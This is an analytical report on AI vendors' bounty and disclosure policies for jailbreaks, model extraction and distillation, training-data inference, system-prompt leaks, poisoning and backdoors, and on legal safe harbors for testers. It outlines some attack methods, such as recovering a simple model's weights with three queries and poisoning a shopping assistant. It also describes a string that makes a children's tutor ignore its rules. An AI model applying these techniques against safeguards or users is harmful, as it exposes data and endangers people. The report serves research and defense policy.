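### OpenAI's biological bounties

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks mainly through private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. Its biological campaigns have required one prompt that works on every question in a set. The prompt must work from an empty conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation system, so it has to get past both the model's training and the checks around it.

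| Program | Full challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Five biology questions, in Codex Desktop only | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| Continuing program, from July 2026 | A preset biosafety challenge for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models | $50,000 |

The first two programs reserved the top reward for the first successful entry. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could still give smaller awards for partial success.

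OpenAI pays only the first winner, so it doesn't have to decide whether two successful jailbreaks are duplicates. This is risky for researchers, because someone who finds a different universal jailbreak a day later may get nothing. Anthropic's terms are more generous because they offer payment for each novel universal jailbreak.

The number of questions affects which jailbreaks can win. Suppose a prompt gets a dangerous answer to any given question 80% of the time, and the results are independent. Its chance of answering every question in one run is

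ten questions: 0.8¹⁰ = 11%

five questions: 0.8⁵ = 33%

This prompt is three times as likely to pass the shorter test, if the questions are equally hard. The results probably aren't independent, since a prompt that defeats the filters once may defeat them again on similar questions. But the example shows that a very dangerous jailbreak can fail the full challenge. A person who wanted the information could try again or rephrase the question, whereas the contest required a single prompt.

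On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 campaign into an ongoing program and doubled the top reward. Researchers must still apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes in scope. It is unclear from the announcement whether only the first universal jailbreak earns the full amount.

The July announcement gives no results, such as the number of entries or whether anyone had won, so the higher reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have wanted more people to attempt a challenge nobody had completed, or it may have decided after seeing earlier entries that the findings were worth more. Published results would help outsiders judge the safeguards, although a lack of winners would mean little if few skilled people had taken part.

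### Cybersecurity jailbreaks and how to rate them

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened another channel, a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in that model. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026), the security researcher Chema Alonso calls the program a bug bounty and a major change in the importance companies give to jailbreaks. In its two announcements, Anthropic invites reports for review but doesn't mention payment.

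Anthropic also published a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Levels run from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. To set the level, reviewers assess four things:

- *capability gain*, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- *breadth*, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- *ease of weaponization*, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
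- *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it that month would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

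The scale lets reviewers test whether information is already available by giving the same task to weaker models and ordinary security tools and comparing the results, as Anthropic did with the Amazon report. Alonso expects the scale to make published jailbreaks easier to compare, because many papers measure only how often a technique gets past a list of blocked prompts, and not whether the answers would help an attacker.

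Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers rate a jailbreak as more severe if no repair is likely soon, whereas under the rules of OpenAI's safety bounty, the lack of a clear repair can make a report ineligible. Both rules make sense, because a company deciding how urgently to respond should worry more about a weakness it can't repair, while a program that buys bug fixes has less use for a report of one. But if no program pays for such reports, researchers have less reason to look for the jailbreaks that would worry the vendor most.

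If Anthropic used the scale to set rewards, the discoverability score could also lead it to pay careful researchers less. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher has kept secret can score zero. That correctly reflects the immediate risk, but Anthropic would need to set the reward for a report separately from its urgency.

### Where other jailbreak reports go

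A researcher whose jailbreak doesn't fit one of these programs can usually still report it, but shouldn't expect payment. Anthropic asks people to email a dedicated address for model safety concerns, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem.

Google takes jailbreak reports through the feedback buttons in its products. It notes that its rules on generative AI make an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, so journalists, academics and security researchers can produce otherwise forbidden content to report vulnerabilities.

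Microsoft lists 11 kinds of content problem, including CBRN material, election misinformation, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, sexual content and unfair treatment of particular groups. It classifies these issues only as in scope or out of scope, with no severity rating, so a content report would have had no place in the reward table of the 2024 Copilot rules. Microsoft's security team can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the reporting tools in its products or to a separate form.

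An unusual jailbreak might qualify under OpenAI's provision for unlisted flaws that harm users directly and have a discrete fix.

Some researchers may do better with an outside organization. Mozilla's bounty program 0DIN lists jailbreaks that affect several companies' models, so it suits findings that no single vendor is responsible for. Its entries give a severity, often low, but not the amount 0DIN paid. Contests also pay for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Contest organizers can pay for many attacks within a limited period and can choose tasks that no vendor's bounty covers.

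### What the paid programs select for

The vendors' private programs mainly reward a few severe, general failures in subjects the vendors chose in advance. Suppose a researcher finds a simple prompt that makes a chatbot encourage self-harm almost every time. The biological programs would pay nothing for it, even if thousands of vulnerable people used the chatbot. Microsoft might investigate it, Google would want it reported through product feedback, and OpenAI might consider a reward if the researcher could suggest a specific fix.

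Biology is a reasonable first subject for jailbreak bounties because a successful attack could kill many people and a company can test a jailbreak against a fixed set of questions. Such a test is harder to write for self-harm or hate speech, where the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and on the earlier conversation. The choice of subject therefore depends on what vendors can measure as well as what they fear most.

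Programs emphasize universal jailbreaks for a similar reason. Causing serious harm often takes several steps, and Anthropic points out that a broader technique is more likely to help with all of them. But a person with relevant training may need help with only one difficult step. Anthropic's draft cybersecurity scale lets reviewers raise the severity of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough. Its biological bounty has no such rule, and OpenAI offers only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success.

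## How do vendors treat model extraction, data leakage and data poisoning?

Most policies that mention model extraction, training-data attacks or data poisoning accept reports of them, but each vendor sets its own conditions, so Microsoft can rate a discovery Critical when Google considers it out of scope.

### Exact weights or a working copy

Google's 2023 criteria accept reports of model theft only if the attacker obtains the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Microsoft's severity table gives the example of "a functionally equivalent copy" that an attacker makes using only the original model's responses. Microsoft rates this Critical if the original's architecture or weights are confidential and Low if they are public.

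Microsoft's approach goes back to at least 2019, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote guidance for assessing machine-learning flaws at the company. They defined model stealing as recreating a model "by legitimately querying it." One method they list, equation solving, can recover a simple model exactly. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability p that a borrower will default from two numbers, x₁ and x₂:

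log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If the service reveals p and accepts any input, an attacker can steal the whole model with three queries, submitting (0, 0) to find b, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) to find the two weights.

A large language model has billions of weights and no formula this simple, so someone who only asks it questions has little chance of meeting Google's threshold. An attacker is more likely to meet it by finding the weights themselves, for example in badly protected storage. Microsoft treats that as ordinary information disclosure, because its model-stealing category covers only what people can infer by using the model. The two companies' categories therefore overlap very little:

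| What the attacker does | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a confidential weights file from open storage | Model theft | Ordinary information disclosure |
| Works out the exact confidential weights from answers | Model theft | Model stealing, Critical |
| Trains a close imitation of a confidential model on its answers | Out of scope | Model stealing, Critical if the copy is close enough |

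Google appears to have kept its threshold for model extraction. A March 2025 copy of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still required attacks to extract a model's exact architecture or weights. The AI program that replaced those rules in October 2025 covers attacks that extract model parameters, according to SecurityWeek. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the parameters as complete and confidential, and gives exposed Google APIs as an example of how they might leak. "Complete" is about as strict as "exact," and the newer wording may be narrower because it is unclear whether stealing only the architecture still qualifies.

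### An imitation trained on a model's answers

Suppose Daniel, an outside researcher, sends a company's chatbot a million questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. His model performs almost as well as the original, and he reports this to the company.

Google would probably reject the report, because Daniel doesn't have the weights. Two models with completely different weights can behave almost identically, so improving the imitation wouldn't help him.

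Daniel's report resembles Microsoft's example, but he would have to show that his copy is close enough to the original. Microsoft counts a flaw of this kind only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of accuracy. Its table doesn't specify that level, or whether "functionally equivalent" means the same score or the same answers. If both models get 90% of a test right, they may agree on as few as 80% of the questions, because each can fail on a different tenth. Daniel's model could therefore match the original's score and still be a poor guide to how the original would answer a particular question.

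He might also have broken the rules for testing. In December 2024, Microsoft's Copilot bounty prohibited automated testing that generates significant traffic and any use that violates the service's terms. A smaller experiment would be less likely to break these rules, but it would be weaker evidence that someone could copy the model. If the flaw lay in an OpenAI model behind Copilot, the current rules in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* would direct him to report it to OpenAI.

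Microsoft's reward for finding a way to infer confidential information from a model depends on the product. By May 2026, the Copilot program paid at most $8,000, down from $30,000 in December 2024. In March 2026, the maximum for Dynamics, Microsoft's business software, was still $30,000.

The Copilot program also cut its rewards for prompt injection from their 2024 levels. Under the May 2026 rules, reporting the leak of Maria's emails would earn $2,000 to $8,000 if the leak needed no click and $1,250 to $4,000 if it needed one.

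### Revealing a model's reasoning

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has a category for model output that reveals "proprietary information related to reasoning." Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide some or all of this text from users. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these transcripts are the most valuable data for teaching a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Someone who could make a model reveal them could train another model on its worked solutions as well as its final answers.

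OpenAI's announcement doesn't define the category further. The clearest case seems to be a prompt that exposes a hidden transcript of the model's reasoning. Outside researchers may find this hard to verify, because a model asked for its reasoning can also generate a plausible but false account, and only OpenAI can check the output against the actual transcript.

Daniel's million ordinary answers probably wouldn't qualify, since OpenAI provides such answers to any customer. But if he had bypassed OpenAI's limits on automated use to collect them, he could report the bypass separately. The program accepts ways to bypass anti-automation controls, manipulate signals of an account's trustworthiness, or evade suspensions and bans. OpenAI may therefore pay for reports of flaws that make copying easier.

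### Large-scale copying as a breach of terms

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When competitors do it without permission, vendors mostly trace and close the accounts involved, as they would for other abuse of their services.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. A busy legitimate customer could also reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so counting one account's messages would not reliably identify a copier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic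 introduced tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts. It also strengthened verification for some account types, including research accounts, which could make Daniel's experiment harder to run.

OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter on February 12, 2026, that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. US developers themselves face accusations of training their models on other people's data without permission, according to the same article.

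Distillation attacks had grown in scale by September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges. The attackers used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. Stealing a key is a conventional security breach, but the queries sent with it may look like any other customer's.

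Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new defenses reduced the data taken by 90 to 99%, a figure that mainly concerns Claude's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Copiers could still train on final answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

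Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and blocked networks that people used to disguise repeated extraction attempts. It also limited how reasoning data can move between accounts and added a classifier to stop attempts to extract that data. Anthropic reports that the classifier's false positive rate is less than 0.1%.

Treating the collection of ordinary answers as a breach of terms makes sense, because the product is working as intended and there is no bug to fix. Anthropic's protections for reasoning are closer to security fixes, since they close particular routes to text it wants to protect. An outsider who found another route would have something specific to report, and a bounty could encourage such reports. A bounty would do much less to stop mass copying, because the copiers have no reason to report themselves and outsiders can't see the patterns across accounts that the vendor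 can.

### Training data

Google's 2023 criteria accept attacks that reconstruct training examples if the examples contain sensitive, non-public information. Microsoft instead assigns a severity that depends on both the attack and the confidentiality of the data:

| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
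| An unknown detail of a training record (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sufficiently accurate copy of a training record (reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record. For example, someone who knows a patient's age and town might use a medical model to infer the diagnosis.

Microsoft explains its data labels in a separate severity table for online services. Highly confidential data includes payment and customer data, while confidential data includes private source code. General data is less sensitive internal data, such as a zip code that isn't linked to a person. Public data includes open-source code and published financial reports.

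Google and Microsoft differ most on membership inference. Google uses the term for training-data extraction in general, but its rule requires the attacker to reconstruct the data. Proving only that a record was in the training data does not satisfy that rule, however damaging the discovery, so the researcher would have to argue that the finding meets Google's general standards for a security or abuse issue. Microsoft would rate the same finding Moderate if the data is confidential.

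Even then, the reward would be small. Microsoft added Moderate flaws to its Copilot bounty in February 2025, and this kind of report can earn $250 to $1,000 under that program, while the Dynamics program pays nothing for a Moderate flaw of the same type.

Both companies' rules are hard to apply to personal information that is already online. Suppose a model outputs a private person's home address, memorized from a stalker's web page. The address is sensitive but no longer secret, so it would probably fail Google's test. Microsoft defines public data as data "designed for public consumption," which hardly describes this address, so a higher rating seems possible. But Microsoft wrote its labels for data that businesses own or manage, so they don't fit a private person's address well. However the companies rate the output, it may harm the person by revealing the address to people who would never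 have found the page.

In its AI table, Microsoft also rates extracting another user's confidential input to a model as Important, the same rating as reconstructing a confidential training record.

### System prompts

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to a model, such as what tone to use and which subjects to avoid. Microsoft puts system-prompt extraction out of scope even when the prompt is confidential, whereas Google's 2023 criteria make an exception for sensitive information.

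If a developer had put a database password in the prompt, Google's rule would cover the leak. At Microsoft, the researcher would need to report a consequence of the leak, such as access to customer records. The ordinary security categories could cover that access, but the testing rules limit how far a researcher may go to prove it.

Microsoft's rule is easier to apply because, under Google's, a researcher can't know whether a system prompt qualifies before extracting it, and most prompts probably contain nothing secret. Microsoft's rule also encourages developers to assume that users will eventually read the prompt, which is sensible given how often people persuade chatbots to reveal theirs. But it gives researchers less reason to look for the occasional prompt that contains a password.

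Microsoft's bounty rules have become stricter about prompt leaks. In December 2024, the Copilot rules excluded cases in which the supposedly leaked prompt was made up by the model. By May 2026, they excluded all attacks that aim to leak any part of the prompt, so Microsoft's staff no longer need to work out whether the text is real.

### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples

Google accepts reports of data poisoning and backdoors only when the model's output is used to change a victim's account or data. For a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to reliably trigger the behavior in a model that Google owns and operates.

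A version of Microsoft's severity table that includes poisoning sets a lower threshold. It rates poisoning Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content they see directly, and Low if only the attacker is affected.

Suppose attackers corrupt a shopping assistant's training data so that it recommends their brand of heater to everyone. Under Microsoft's table this is Critical, because other customers see the recommendations. The attack doesn't meet Google's condition unless the assistant also acts on the recommendations, for instance by placing orders from customers' accounts. If the heaters are dangerous, customers who buy one on the assistant's advice could suffer the same harm as customers whose assistant buys one for them.

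Microsoft no longer lists a Copilot reward for poisoning. Its December 2024 rules offered up to $30,000 for model manipulation, the category that includes poisoning and backdoors. Microsoft removed the category on September 16, 2025, to match its severity classification for AI systems, which suggests the classification had dropped poisoning too. Researchers could still report poisoning but could no longer look up the likely payment.

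Few outsiders could prove a poisoning attack. A researcher might show that anyone can edit a dataset a vendor uses, but showing the effect on the finished model would mean corrupting a product that other people rely on. The high eligibility rate that Piao and colleagues found for poisoning may therefore place little burden on vendors.

Google judges adversarial examples by whether the altered input defeats a security control. Small changes that reliably get a malicious file past a malware filter could qualify because an attacker can exploit the mistake, but a few changed pixels that make a photo app mistake a cat for a dog wouldn't. Google doesn't require the researcher to show that the file has harmed anyone.

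Microsoft judges adversarial examples by the same effects as prompt injections, so it treats an altered input that only changes the model's output as a content issue. This rule doesn't clearly cover some attacks. Marshall and colleagues describe trolls who use certain words so that an automated moderator learns to ban those words, which then locks out innocent users whose names match them. Nobody's data leaks, and the trolls gain no privileges, but people lose access to the service. Google's rule seems to fit this case better if the moderator counts as a security control.

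### Are vendors protecting their own property?

Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept reports of model extraction to protect their intellectual property. Google's own explanation supports this, since it gives the same reason for making the protection of its models a high priority. The restriction to confidential models also fits, because a company loses little when someone extracts weights it has already published.

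But the rewards don't fit this explanation. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists model theft among the "smaller issues," and the maximum reward for reporting it is a quarter of the maximum for changing a victim's account or data. If Google were mainly concerned about its property, it would probably offer more for reports of model theft, since the model may have cost a fortune to train.

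Vendors' commercial interests don't explain what they exclude. Competitors might like to read a vendor's system prompt, which is the vendor's own work, yet Microsoft excludes reports of system prompt extraction. A company could lose more business to an imitation of its model than to the theft of an old model's weights, but Google accepts only reports of the theft.

Extraction can also harm customers. Marshall and colleagues point out that attackers can use a copy of a model to prepare adversarial examples privately, then try them on the original. Someone who copied a spam filter could test thousands of messages on the copy without the owner noticing. An approximate copy can be good enough for this, which is an argument for Microsoft's broader definition.

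A simpler explanation is that stolen weights fit the usual idea of a security flaw, because confidential information has leaked and staff can verify the report by comparing the researcher's file with the original. A model that imitates the original is harder to verify, and a leaked system prompt may contain nothing worth protecting. Vendors probably list model extraction partly to protect their property, but ease of verification better explains which reports Google accepts.

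## What do the policies leave out?

Many AI vendors' policies omit terms that protect researchers, such as a promise not to sue and a deadline for the vendor to reply. Even detailed policies offer little protection to people who test how a model behaves. Few vendors accept reports of harmful or false output, though such output accounts for a large share of publicly reported AI incidents.

### Missing terms

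Piao and colleagues checked the 168 policies they collected for 15 elements. They compared the 48 policies that mentioned AI with the 120 that did not:

| Element | Policies silent on AI | Policies that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 18% | 67% |
| Response times | 31% | 65% |
| List of ineligible flaws | 41% | 79% |
| List of products in scope | 49% | 88% |
| Rules for engaging with the program | 39% | 73% |
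| Rules on publishing a flaw | 50% | 56% |
| Duty to comply with laws | 36% | 46% |

Only 6% of vendors cover all 15 elements, and nearly 40% cover fewer than six. Model providers do best, with 25% covering everything.

Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause a company to add a safe harbor, since companies with experienced security teams are more likely to do both. Some of the policies that don't mention AI are short notices that give little more than an email address, but these account for only a small part of the gap. Even if none of the 21 vendors with a bare security contact mentions AI or offers a safe harbor, excluding them raises the share of policies with a safe harbor, among those that don't mention AI, from 18% to only about 22%.

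When a policy gives no response time, researchers don't know when to send a reminder or contact someone else. The table understates this problem because some of the commitments it counts are as vague as a promise to reply "as soon as possible." Omitting a list of ineligible flaws mostly wastes researchers' time, since they may spend days documenting something the vendor never intended to accept.

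Legal terms are often too general to help. Three quarters of the silent policies with a compliance clause name no law and contain only a general request to obey applicable laws. Only 9% of all silent policies name a specific law, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the EU's data protection regulation. Researchers can look up a named law, but a compliance clause still gives them duties without protecting them. If the policy has no safe harbor, the clause may make them less willing to test anything.

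### What protection does a model tester have?

A safe harbor may not cover people who test models. Anthropic (2026) ran an unpaid disclosure program until May 7, 2026, and promised not to take legal action over research that followed the program's policy. The program's terms excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

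Suppose Priya persuaded Claude to explain how to make a poison, then emailed the successful prompt to Anthropic. Anthropic's policy invited people to email jailbreaks, so a lawsuit against her would have been hard to justify. But she had no clear promise of legal protection, because the safe harbor covered only research that followed the policy, which excluded her kind of test.

The program, hosted by HackerOne, also carried HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, which conflicts with Anthropic's wording. The Gold Standard would have helped Priya little, since it covers traditional systems such as websites and software.

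Anthropic's current bounty policy no longer lists adversarial testing as an exclusion, but it still puts jailbreaks out of scope and directs reports of them to an email address. The safe harbor protects good-faith research into "vulnerabilities" under the policy. Priya could argue that a jailbreak is a vulnerability and that the policy invited her report. Anthropic could reply that her test was out of scope, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic's "sole determination."

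In HackerOne's record for the current bounty, the fields for both of the platform's safe harbors are blank. Anthropic may have adopted neither, or nobody may have filled in the fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which was still on the company's website in June 2026, keeps the old exclusion of adversarial testing and gives a different email address for jailbreaks.

Researchers accepted into Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty have clearer permission because the company gives them a model to attack, but only for authorized testing within the program. Anyone who wants to study self-harm or racial bias in Claude has to rely on the public policy, whose terms are less certain.

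Other vendors use more generous wording. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and allows a limited exemption from its site rules. A researcher who misreads the scope of that program therefore faces less legal risk.

### Proposals for a wider safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their models in good faith. A company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbor). It would also promise to try not to suspend their accounts, and to offer an appeal if it did (a technical safe harbor). Both would cover any behavior that the company's usage rules normally forbid, including harmful output.

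The second commitment matters because a company can suspend an account more easily than it can sue. The researchers know of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its image generator copied existing works, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. The paper leaves out most other cases to protect the people involved, and its account of how fear affects research comes from informal discussions among colleagues. It is good evidence that suspensions happen, but it can't show how common they are.

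HackerOne (2026) has since turned part of the idea into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it launched on January 20. Companies on its platform can choose to adopt it. The text covers attempts to bypass a model's safety rules and tests for unintended output. The table compares it with Anthropic's bounty policy and the 2024 proposal.

| Protection | Anthropic, May 2026 | Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | HackerOne, 2026 |
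|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor won't sue | Yes, for research under the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor treats the research as authorized | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor waives conflicting terms of service | Not stated | Yes, for the research only | To a limited extent |
| Vendor supports the researcher if a third party sues | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor protects the researcher's account | Not stated | Reasonable efforts, with an appeal | Not stated in the announcement |
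| Who judges good faith | Anthropic | Not the vendor alone | Vendor and researcher together, guided by accepted practice |

Longpre and colleagues respond to the concern that criminals would pose as researchers to claim the legal safe harbor by arguing that protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterward. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not be protected.

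The reply is weaker for the technical safe harbor. A company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving, and a researcher asking about nerve agents looks much like anyone else asking about them. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for misuse through their own access keys. This would make suspensions less arbitrary, but an independent hobbyist might find no institution willing to vouch. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could also choose only friendly partners. They also suggest a transparent appeal after a suspension, which is open to everyone but leaves the researcher without access until the appeal is decided.

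No company can promise immunity from criminal law. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, thinks this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Even with a vendor's permission, a person who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping the evidence. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance on this.

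Vendors can extend their promises quickly. OpenAI added research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact limits were unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that still no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

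HackerOne's AI safe harbor may spread faster because a company can adopt it by changing a setting. But companies have to opt in to it, while HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs. Adopting the AI version also doesn't change a program's scope, so a vendor could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to read the report.

### Who decides whether something is a flaw?

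Anthropic also reserves "sole discretion" to decide whether a reported vulnerability exists. This rarely matters when the researcher can show a stolen file as proof, but it matters more when the claim is that a model is biased, because the vendor may hold the only data that could settle the question.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a process in which the vendor no longer makes that decision alone. The vendor publishes a detailed model card that states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which problems the vendor knows about. A flaw is behavior that contradicts those statements. The reporter submits inputs and the outputs they produced, and software checks that the behavior is real. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data without releasing it.

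Suppose a card states that a malware detector misses 10% of malicious files, and a researcher sends in 50 files that it missed. This proves nothing by itself, because she may have tested 500. If she instead tests 200 malicious files chosen at random and the detector misses 35, the evidence is much better. She should expect 20 misses, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2

Her result is about 3.5 standard deviations too high, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. But if she chose files she already knew were hard to detect, the vendor could fairly reject the report. The panel would mainly resolve disputes like this one.

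The process gives vendors a reason to promise very little. A company could state that its model has no protection against prompt injection, and every report of prompt injection would then be out of scope. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" rule, though someone would still have to decide how many users make a use common. For example, if enough people used a general chatbot for medical questions, the vendor would have to accept reports about its medical answers even if the card never mentioned them.

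Vendors would also have to give up their final say, which the paper acknowledges is a significant departure from current practice. HackerOne and Bugcrowd already mediate disputes over ordinary bugs, but a panel that ruled on political bias would face harder questions than whether a bug exists. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of the proposal's authors explains that the paper leaves out the drawbacks mostly because nobody had tested the process.

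### Flaws in another company's model

Suppose Omar uses a language-learning app that runs on another company's model. He finds that a string of characters makes the app's tutor ignore its rules for talking to children. The app's maker can block that string but can't retrain the model to resist similar ones. The model's developer can, but Omar doesn't know who that is, and the developer may consider the app someone else's product.

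Policies rarely address this situation in detail. None of the 15 elements that Piao and colleagues looked for covers forwarding a report, so their study can't show how many application makers already follow their advice to pass reports on or name the models they use.

The existing rules leave much of the work to the researcher. Anthropic's 2025 policy asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. Under its current bounty program, Anthropic can share a report with third parties and may pay $100 if it coordinates a fix that another company makes. That payment gives a researcher who suspects that the fault lies with another company little financial reason to report it through Anthropic.

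GitHub shares the substance of a report with an affected company only after it has told the researcher and the company has promised not to sue. This protects the researcher, but a company that refuses to promise may not hear about the flaw from GitHub. HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the app's maker adopts it, Omar has a promise from the maker but none from the model's developer.

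Several researchers want a shared system for routing reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, calls for standard reports, legal protection and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centers that would let organizations subscribe to reports. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3," for instance, and a government agency to every report with a cybersecurity impact.

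Longpre and colleagues built *FLARE-AI* to do some of this. Existing forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one from the research organization MITRE. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and asks further questions when they are relevant. It turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it. Omar could send one report to several model developers without filling in a form for each.

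Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely. If 20 organizations receive an unfixed flaw and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

FLARE-AI reduces one risk by not storing reports centrally by default, but it can't control what recipients do with them. Its creators also warn that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain for later work. Those flaws are difficult because a fix may not reach everyone. For example, if an app's maker had trained its own version of an openly available model, fixing the original would not fix that version.

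### Limits on publication

About half of the policies in the study include rules on publishing a flaw. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation before giving details to the public or any third party. The policy's own text sets no deadline, though Anthropic refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Under the 2024 safe harbor proposal, researchers would instead keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

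The private jailbreak bounty has much stricter terms. Participants must sign an agreement with Anthropic that lets them reveal that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones." Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data they submit.

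Vendors have good reasons for some of this secrecy. It is more reasonable to keep a repaired jailbreak secret than a repaired software bug, because a small variation of the jailbreak may still work on the same model or on another company's.

A jailbreak found through Anthropic's jailbreak program may also work on another company's model, and that company would need to know about it. Under its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. The jailbreak program's published terms include no such exception, so a participant would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI or Google. Anthropic might agree, but participants can't count on that when deciding whether to join. A standing exception for confidential reports to other affected developers would solve the problem without making any jailbreak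 public.

The terms also make the program less attractive to academics, whose careers depend on publishing. Those who stay out give up the reward, free access to the model and clear permission to attack it.

Researchers and vendors have handled serious model flaws without keeping them secret permanently. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* recounts how a team from Google found an attack in 2023 that made ChatGPT diverge from its normal behavior, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. A deadline suits biological jailbreaks less well, because the information may remain dangerous after 90 days. Anthropic could still publish how many universal jailbreaks participants found and how long each took to repair. Outsiders would then learn something about its safeguards without the figures helping an attacker.

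### Harms that few vendors accept

Piao and colleagues sorted about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk to see whether policies cover the problems people encounter. Content-safety issues made up 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accept reports of them.

The problems that vendors usually accept are about as common in the database as those the policies leave out. Security attacks and failures of capability or robustness make up 29% of the incidents, and privacy breaches another 11%.

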